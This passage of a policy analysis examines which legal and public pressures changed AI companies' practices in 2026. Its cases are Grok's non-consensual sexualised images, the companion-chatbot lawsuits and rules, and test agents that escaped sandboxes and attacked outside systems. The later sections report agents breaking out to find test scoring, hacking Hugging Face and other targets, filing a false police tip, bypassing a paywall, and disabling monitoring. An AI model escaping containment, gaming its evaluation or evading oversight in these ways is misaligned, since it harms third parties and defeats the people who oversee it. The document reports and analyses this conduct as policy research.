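The restrictions worked fairly well on Grok's public account. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) found that the share of its images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half around New Year to below 10% by 13–14 January. X didn't announce its block until the evening of the 14th, so most of that fall must have come from the paywall or from unannounced safeguards. Conger and colleagues found that after the block Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

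Grok changed much less in private. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports a test by nine Reuters reporters, who gave the chatbot clothed photos of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualised or humiliating versions and often said that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, a difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if xAI had changed nothing.

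The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time, so refusing was technically possible. Grok's compliance in this test may have been legal in the United States, because the reporters did not ask for nudity, which American law on abusive images is more likely to cover.

Later checks kept finding such images. In April, NBC News found dozens posted on X in the previous month, according to NewsX's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Under Fire*. Anews' *Grok is in trouble again due to Deepfake content* (2026) describes one workaround, in which users combined a photo of a famous person with a drawing of someone else in a sexual pose. In June, WIRED checked hundreds of public Grok Imagine links and found that dozens led to sexualised images or videos, some made without the subject's consent. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting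 Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the material came down after WIRED asked about it.

None of these later checks measured how often Grok made such images, so they can't be compared directly with the January counts. They show that the limits did not block all such images, but they are consistent with a very large drop in the number on X.

### Why xAI acted

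When X introduced the paywall, no government had yet blocked Grok or fined anyone over the images. X had faced heavy public criticism and received letters from several regulators, and either the criticism or the letters could have prompted the change. The paywall also suited X commercially. Its head of product said on 6 January that use of the site was at a record high, and AI Forensics complained that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

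Social Media Today's *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* attributes xAI's restriction of 14 January to threats of regional bans. Indonesia and Malaysia had imposed such bans a few days earlier. The geo-blocking supports this account, because a company worried only about its reputation would have little reason to follow each country's laws. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) notes that some governments lifted their bans once safeguards were in place. Similarly, OpenAI changed ChatGPT in 2023 to regain access to the Italian market.

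California's investigation probably didn't cause the restriction. X announced the restriction only hours after the attorney general acted, which is very little time to design and test such a change. At most, the investigation could have affected when X announced something it had already prepared.

Pressure from app stores could instead explain X's changes to Grok. On 9 January three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Neither company removed them, but losing access to iPhones would have hurt X far more than losing access to Malaysia, and outsiders don't know what, if anything, either company told X privately. Public criticism is also part of the explanation, since the block on Grok's public account applied even in countries that had not threatened X.

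The outside counts may also have influenced which images xAI restricted. Researchers could count the images Grok posted publicly, and those became much rarer. xAI did less to restrict images that people made privately in the app, which nobody outside the company could count. Companies that sold facial-analysis software had similarly improved most on the task that auditors had tested.

### Europe's investigation and its ban

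The EU's Digital Services Act already required the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and to send the European Commission a special risk report before launching a feature that could seriously change those risks. The Commission is examining whether X met either requirement for Grok (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026).

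Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X never assessed Grok in its risk reports. The investigation under the Act still had no outcome on 3 December, more than ten months after it opened. The Commission had fined X €120 million for other breaches of the same law less than four weeks before the flood of images began, but the fine evidently did not make X more careful about Grok.

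National courts could act faster. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that on 26 March a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people in images, with a penalty for each day it failed to comply. SpaceX, which had bought xAI, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million when it prepared to sell shares. Those risks gave SpaceX a financial reason to fix the problem, yet WIRED found new examples of such images in the same month as Clubic's report.

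The EU also banned undressing apps. The European Parliament had called for action against them in November 2025, before the Grok episode, and in March 2026 it added a ban to its proposed changes to the AI Act. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about 11 months after Musk's bikini picture. That is quick for EU legislation, partly because the Parliament could add the ban to an amendment already under negotiation.

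The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the EU bans selling or using AI systems that generate sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026) cites a law firm's view that the ban also covers an ordinary image generator if users can predictably get such images from it without significant technical changes and it lacks adequate protection. The Reuters test suggests this matters for Grok, though a bikini picture may not count as intimate under the ban.

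The ban reaches far more companies than the pressure on xAI did. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue mapped 181 undressing websites, which together averaged more than 40 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Most of these sites have no reputation to protect, so public criticism is unlikely to change them.

Enforcement will be difficult, though. According to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires. The Commission began with companies it could reach more easily, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

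### Lawsuits over companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, partner or fictional character in a continuing relationship with the user. Character.AI specialises in them, but many teenagers use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in much the same way. These conversations are private, so nobody could count the harmful ones the way researchers had counted Grok's posts. Much of what the public knows about them comes from transcripts that parents found and included in their lawsuits.

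| Date | Pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son | Character.AI announces crisis-line messages and stricter content limits for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | It announces a separate model for teenagers |
| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI says it will add parental controls |
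| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders seven companies to explain how they protect minors | OpenAI launches its controls on 29 September |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signs SB 243 | Character.AI announces on 29 October that it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT coached him. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. OpenAI released parental controls 34 days later. They let a parent link to a teenager's account, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress.

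The Raines' lawsuit fits the dates best. OpenAI promised parental controls 16 days before the FTC's inquiry and launched them before SB 243 became law. But the lawsuit wasn't the only pressure that week, because 44 attorneys general had written to AI companies the day before it was filed, threatening to hold them responsible for harm to children. OpenAI may also have been working on the controls already, since a company can seldom build such a feature from nothing in a month. In that case, the lawsuit may have sped up the work or only changed how OpenAI announced it.

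The controls were also a shallow change, because they apply only to a linked account and a teenager can avoid them by logging out or opening another account. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages from their behaviour, which could protect teenagers whose parents have not linked an account. How many it protects depends on how often the estimates are right, and only OpenAI has the data to check this across all its users.

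### Character.AI shuts out minors

Character.AI went much further than OpenAI. On 29 October 2025 it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November, and would limit their daily chat time until then. The announcement came a year after Garcia's lawsuit, and the company had tried milder measures in between.

SB 243 did not require companies to limit how long teenagers could chat. CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) describes the law's main duties as a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI. The reminders are required only for users the company knows to be minors. An injured user can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

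Lawsuits are a better explanation, especially after May 2025, when the judge in Garcia's case refused to dismiss it. She would not accept, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution. The ruling made a trial much more likely. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others.

Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. That was too late to explain the decision, but the company may have known for weeks that the bill was coming. The FTC's orders probably contributed, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they went to seven companies and Character.AI went further than most of the others.

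Cost may explain the difference. Character.AI's chief executive said that minors made up less than 10% of its users. They accounted for little of its revenue and most of the lawsuits, so giving them up was probably an easy commercial decision. The same step would cost a company much more if teenagers were a large part of its business.

### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had helped write. The group then proposed a California ballot measure with similar rules for November 2026. In December OpenAI responded with a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243, and critics called it an attempt to block stronger protections.

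A month later the two sides merged their proposals. The joint measure required companies to estimate users' ages and submit to independent audits of child-safety risks. It also banned advertising aimed at children and barred chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them. Common Sense gave up its demand to keep minors away from any chatbot capable of erotic talk. The measure needed 546,651 signatures to reach the ballot, but Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243, wanted the legislature to handle the issue instead.

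The legislature passed SB 1119 on 31 August, before the election. According to *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026), the bill included age checks, tools for parents and independent audits. Newsom signed it on 10 September as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Much of what the ballot measure proposed therefore became law without a public vote.

Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that the law also makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against outputs including encouragement of self-harm, romantic role-play, excessive flattery and manipulation that isolates users from family and friends. This could require deeper changes than SB 243. A company can add a three-hour reminder without changing its model, but models learn flattery during training, and it is hard to filter out afterwards.

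OpenAI negotiated over the bill and then supported it, although a year earlier it had argued against state AI laws. The ballot measure is a good explanation for why the company moved from a December proposal that repeated existing law to a January one that added audits. Common Sense could have put something stricter to voters, and a ballot measure is harder to amend than a statute. The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's hope of a single national standard could also have made it more willing to reach a deal. Forlini reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon also took part in the talks, and that the law's duties don't apply to Anthropic because it doesn't allow users under 18.

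### China's companion rules

In April 2026, China published rules on human-like chatbots that took effect on 15 July. Services must detect emotional distress, step in during a crisis and remind users to take a break after two hours, according to *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) from the state news agency Xinhua. Companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or relative, as Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports, and children under 14 need a parent's consent to use any of these services.

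The companies acted before the deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 5 July in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing the custom characters users had created on their chatbots. Xinhua says Yuanbao, a third large service, also suspended its agent features.

Officials can stop a service from registering new users or shut it down, which threatens the whole product. Fines can't have been the main reason for the changes, because companies of this size would barely notice them. According to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada yeni tehlike* (2026), fines range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, rising to a maximum of 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) for serious harm to someone's life or health.

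The rules are the most likely cause of the withdrawal, because the companies removed these features so close to the deadline. ByteDance and Alibaba may also have been glad to drop features that were expensive to supervise. Adults lost their custom characters too, which the rules on minors did not require, and many users objected.

### Speed, depth, coverage and durability

xAI first restricted Grok about eight days after Musk's picture, while Character.AI took a year to shut out minors. The visibility of the harm probably explains much of this difference. Anybody could see Grok's images on X and researchers could count them in days, but it took a death and a lawsuit to make a teenager's conversations public. National bans then added to the pressure on xAI within days of its first restriction, whereas a lawsuit may take years to reach trial.

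There is no good evidence in either case that pressure changed what a model had learned. xAI restricted access and blocked some requests, but the Reuters test shows that Grok could still carry out the rest. OpenAI gave parents new settings. Character.AI went further by giving teenagers a separate model, but later decided this was not enough and removed open-ended chat for them. Removing open-ended chat was the most thorough of the American changes, provided the company can tell who is under 18.

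Each product change covered one company, so a teenager excluded from Character.AI can use another chatbot, and someone Grok refuses can visit an undressing site. Laws formally cover more companies, but Adam's Law depends on companies estimating ages correctly, and the European ban depends on regulators that some countries have not appointed.

The voluntary changes may also not last. xAI could remove its limits outside the EU wherever no law requires them. SB 243 does not stop Character.AI from readmitting minors, and Adam's Law, as Forlini describes it, allows companies to serve them under certain conditions. If Character.AI could meet those conditions cheaply, it might readmit teenagers.

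Nearly all of these companies acted before a law required them to, but after someone started or threatened legal action. ByteDance and Alibaba acted between the publication of a rule and its start date, and OpenAI acted after a lawsuit. xAI introduced its paywall after regulators demanded answers from X, and blocked edits to images of real people after the first national bans. It is easy to underestimate the influence of law because a company that moves early appears to have acted voluntarily, but also easy to overestimate it because AI companies now face so many lawsuits and bills that almost any product change will follow one of them.

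Comparing companies avoids some of this difficulty. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the requests that Grok accepted, although their developers faced much the same laws in the United States and Britain, where the Reuters reporters worked. Existing law therefore can't explain why Grok lacked the safeguards the other three had. The other developers had chosen to build safeguards earlier, while xAI had launched an image tool with a "spicy" mode for adult content.

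## Which pressures changed practice after AI agents attacked outside systems in 2026

Grok's images and Character.AI's conversations did harm through products the public was using. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked another company's computers during a test. Laws about products on the market are awkward to apply to tests, and OpenAI seems to have made its first changes before any authority used legal powers to question it about the attack.

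### What the agents did, and who noticed

OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* traces the attack to an evaluation on 9 July and reports that the agents were looking for the solution to their test. METR, which later investigated with Redwood Research, thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked.

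About 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Hardwareluxx reports that the attack did not affect the other models, datasets and packages that customers use.

OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. It announced the incident on 21 July, probably largely because Hugging Face already knew and OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. OpenAI officials had kept quiet for weeks about the German website that their agents hijacked in the spring.

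Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had entered the production systems of outside organisations, after a configuration error left test environments connected to the internet. Hardwareluxx thinks OpenAI's attack prompted the review, which is likely given the timing. Otherwise, Anthropic might not have found the breaches.

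More incidents became public in the autumn. OpenAI's models had accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face attack, but the press didn't report it until late September. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofits filed against five AI companies on 12 November, lists several others, including an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

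These incidents vary widely in seriousness, so a count of them is hard to interpret. OpenAI told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". But IBTimes UK points out that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

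### The first changes, and the reports and letter that followed

In the weeks after the attack, OpenAI promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments, and much more spending on ways to intervene quickly when a model misbehaves, according to the Los Angeles Times. The company also disconnected its research clusters from the internet.

On 7 August OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra and tightened its monitoring of the model. Later that month it announced a two-week pause in part of its training. Both pauses were short, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

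METR and Redwood's report on the attack came out on 26 August, about a week after OpenAI announced the training pause, so it can't have caused either pause. The investigators also conducted a separate review of OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August, so they may have influenced the company privately before the report came out.

The published report seems to have had more effect on people outside OpenAI's management. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic within days of reading it. Employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's Jasmine Wang, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked for slower AI development. In September Amodei argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that developers should control the speed of progress, and he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators.

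The shared phrase suggests staff and executives were discussing the same idea, but it doesn't show that one group persuaded the other. The letter's clearest request, slower development, had no visible result at Anthropic until Amodei announced the pretraining delay on 30 November. By then the company had faced months of public criticism and listed its shares.

Warnings from OpenAI staff helped California make its case against the company. In his lawsuit, Bonta quotes current and former employees on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a warning is more persuasive from people who have worked on the models than from a prosecutor.

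### Does the EU AI Act cover a test?

The AI Office first used its new enforcement powers on 24 August, three weeks after gaining them, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked providers of the most advanced models additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

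The AI Office would probably have sent requests like these even without the Hugging Face attack, because a new regulator has to find out what companies are doing, and these requests went to providers whose agents had not attacked anyone. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, later described the first questions to the largest companies as general. They were about using outside experts to test models and monitoring models already on the market, both of which the Act requires from developers of the most capable models.

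On 9 October Virkkunen met the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. According to Punto Informatico, she mentioned losses of control at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and at independent model evaluators. On the panel's advice, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission had found the information the companies had provided voluntarily to be inadequate.

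On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, Virkkunen explained that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

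As her last point shows, a company can report only what it has noticed. OpenAI did not notice that hundreds of agents were attacking another company until the victim got in touch. A deadline of 72 hours or 15 days is of little use if nobody at the company knows there is anything to report, so a reporting duty works much better alongside a duty to monitor.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act applied to the attack. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that legal experts therefore think the Act doesn't cover these incidents. A Commission official partly disagrees. The official said that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

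The official's reading makes sense as policy but is less convincing as an interpretation of the exemption. Legislators can justify exempting a test that harms nobody, but that justification no longer holds once the agents attack someone else's servers. The model, however, is still unreleased after it escapes. Duties that might have prevented the attack, such as assessing and reducing the risk, are also useful only before an escape, when the official accepts that the rules don't apply. A company could therefore be penalised for skipping precautions it had no duty to take at the time.

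OpenAI could struggle to argue that GPT-5.6, one of the two models, was purely experimental and therefore exempt, because it had begun giving the model to selected partners around the end of June, before the attack. But a limited release to partners whom American officials had approved may not count as putting the model on the European market.

California's SB 53 is clearer on some of this, because its reporting duties extend to internal use. The EU dispute could go to court if the AI Office penalises OpenAI or Anthropic over a test. The AI Office had found no breach and imposed no fine when Hardwareluxx described the first questions about the incidents. In November Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

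### California's lawsuit

California had some leverage over OpenAI before the attack because the company needed the attorney general's approval to change its corporate structure in 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

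In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general wrote to Altman. They believed OpenAI "may have violated State and federal law", including consumer protection and data privacy laws (City & State PA, 2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes OpenAI as having "released" an experimental model, although the agents had escaped from a test. The difference could matter in court, because consumer protection law fits a release better than an escape.

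Bonta had opened an investigation by 6 September, and said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The Los Angeles Times dates the subpoena to September and IBTimes UK to October. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about how safely it tested its models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. He also alleges that unsafe testing is a public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK, he argues that the damage careless testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet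 users outweighs its value to society.

Bonta also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping and misusing other people's resources. Proving this would undermine any defence that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

Bonta wants civil penalties, an injunction and a court order to end the nuisance. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. Either the required safeguards or the loss of profits could matter more to OpenAI than the civil penalties.

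Neither of the complaint's two claims is based on SB 53. The title page cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on nuisances, and the opening paragraphs do not mention SB 53. The statute could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If the policy is a published safety framework, that failure is close to what SB 53 penalises.

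He may have preferred the older laws because they are easier to apply here. An attack on a company's servers may not count as a critical safety incident under SB 53. The older laws also let him challenge what OpenAI told customers about its safeguards and ask a judge to change how the company works. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is therefore closer to a test of SB 53 than this lawsuit is. In that dispute, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident" that it complied with the statute.

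Much of the complaint alleges that OpenAI withheld information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's accusation that the company obstructed his investigations. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. These allegations resemble the complaints of outside evaluators who could see only what OpenAI chose to show them. Unlike those evaluators, Bonta can ask a judge to order the company to hand over the rest.

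OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published, stronger safeguards, and a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions. He also objected that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI.

That last complaint is partly right, because Anthropic's models had entered three organisations' systems and Virkkunen named Google DeepMind and Meta as well. But OpenAI's attack was the largest that had become public, and it ran for days without the company noticing. The nonprofits are also less selective, suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They are asking for a court order rather than money.

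California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack (AFP, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). When IBTimes UK reported on the suit, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. The suit therefore can't explain any changes OpenAI had made by then, although the prospect of a suit might.

### Which explanation fits which change

The table sets out the main changes. "Formal demand" means a subpoena or a request under the EU AI Act.

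| Change | When | Before a formal demand? | Verified by outsiders? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reviews its past tests | July | Yes | No | It disclosed three breaches |
| OpenAI isolates its test environments | From summer | Probably | No | OpenAI says its safeguards are stronger |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | 7 August | Yes | No | Ended, and Astra came out on 3 September |
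| OpenAI monitors all use of Astra as an agent | 7 August | Yes | No | In October, OpenAI reported that some internal agents could disable monitoring |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training | August | Yes | No | Ended after two weeks |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | 30 November | No | No | Due to last at least six weeks |

The attack itself best explains the tighter test environments. OpenAI's engineers learned from it exactly which barrier had failed, and the company needed that barrier for its own protection. Bonta alleges that swarms of OpenAI's agents also attacked the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. A company would want to stop that even if there were no regulators and its customers never found out.

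OpenAI announced the pause in work on Astra the day after reviewing test results that suggested the model might be "Critical", so its own evaluation probably determined the date. The Hugging Face attack had made the same result more alarming. A month earlier, OpenAI could have regarded a model's ability to break into well-defended systems as dangerous only if criminals used it, but after July it knew that its models might do so without being asked.

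The training pause is harder to explain. It came about a month after the attack, and OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in. The company had commercial reasons both for and against pausing. It lost time against its rivals by stopping part of its training for two weeks, but a second attack could have driven away customers and led to much stricter regulation. There is little evidence that staff pressure caused the pause, though staff may have argued for it in private.

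Legal exposure may have contributed more to OpenAI's decision than the order of events suggests. No authority had yet served the company with a formal demand about the attack, but its lawyers would have known that breaking into another company's computers can lead to lawsuits. OpenAI was also bound by its 2025 agreement with California, whose attorney general says he was involved from the start. We would need to see OpenAI's internal legal advice to know how much legal exposure mattered.

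Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic helps a little to explain why OpenAI moved first. Days before OpenAI's announcement of 7 August, Anthropic was still saying that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic had disclosed three breaches of its own and faced the same Californian and European laws. The general legal situation therefore can't explain why OpenAI moved first, but the size of OpenAI's attack and its test results for Astra can. However, California had a separate agreement with OpenAI, so the two companies' legal positions differed.

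OpenAI probably expanded its monitoring for several reasons. The attack had shown that the company could miss hundreds of misbehaving agents for days, and researchers from METR and Redwood were examining the monitoring system when OpenAI extended it to Astra. Their presence probably sped up some repairs, but METR and Redwood have not checked the repairs that OpenAI says it made.

Added monitoring is the change whose value is most in doubt. According to Johnson, METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both,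 but together they suggest that added monitoring may not keep pace with more capable agents.

Anthropic's delay in November came after the AI Office's questions, the nonprofits' lawsuit and California's suit against Anthropic's main rival, so it is the only change in the table that clearly followed formal legal action. But Amodei did not attribute it to any specific incident or concern, and he was using it to argue for a federal law that would also bind his competitors. Commercial interest plausibly played a part. The nonprofits quote a statement in Anthropic's share listing documents that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders would bear any of that cost the company had to pay itself, so they have a reason to welcome some caution.

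The formal legal steps had a clearer effect on what companies disclosed than on their practice. OpenAI told Bonta's office of more than 80 losses of control while he was investigating, and the companies have answered the AI Office's first questions. Those answers could lead to deeper changes, particularly if the San Francisco court orders secure testing. But all the changes OpenAI had made to its test environments and monitoring by early December dated from before the lawsuit.

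### When the evaluation causes the harm

Developers run hacking tests to find out whether a model is dangerous before criminals or customers do. They often have to remove the model's safeguards for these tests, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every request. Bonta criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing protections during experiments. The criticism is fair if OpenAI had no other reliable barrier, but testers at CAISI also ask for models with reduced safeguards, and with good reason. OpenAI was at fault in July because it removed one layer of protection while the other, the isolated environment, had a security hole.

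The number of tests makes breaches hard to prevent. Anthropic found three incidents in more than 140,000 runs, or at most about one in 47,000. That failure rate would be excellent for most software, but a company that wanted no more than a 1% chance of any breach in 140,000 independent runs would need a rate of about one in 14 million, which is about 300 times lower.

The calculation somewhat misdescribes the problem because the runs were not independent. The same configuration error, which left test environments online, caused all three incidents. A single mistake like this can allow many breaches, and fixing it can prevent them. OpenAI's agents also cooperated, so the escape of a few helped hundreds of others. Checking the environment before a batch of tests may reduce the danger much more than watching each run afterwards.

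Independent evaluators face the same risk. Virkkunen included them in her list of organisations that had lost control of agents, and most have far fewer security staff than OpenAI. Critics of developers usually want more outsiders to test more capable models with fewer restrictions. If each outsider runs those tests on its own computers, agents could escape from more places. Evaluators working inside a developer avoid some of this danger but depend on the developer's environment, which failed in OpenAI's case.

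Lawsuits could make breaches expensive, which would give developers a good reason to secure their tests, but also a reason to run fewer of them or look less hard for past incidents. Bonta's figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI itself, and Anthropic found its three breaches only because it searched for them. A developer that kept poor records would have given its opponents less evidence to use in court.

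Legislators could reduce that problem by setting containment rules that apply before a test begins, as they do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A developer would have to show that its test environment was sealed and that somebody would notice an escape. The EU official's reading of the AI Act and California's lawsuit both depend on an agent having already escaped. Containment rules would also give developers less reason to hide an escape, because a company that had followed them could report one without admitting that it had broken the law.
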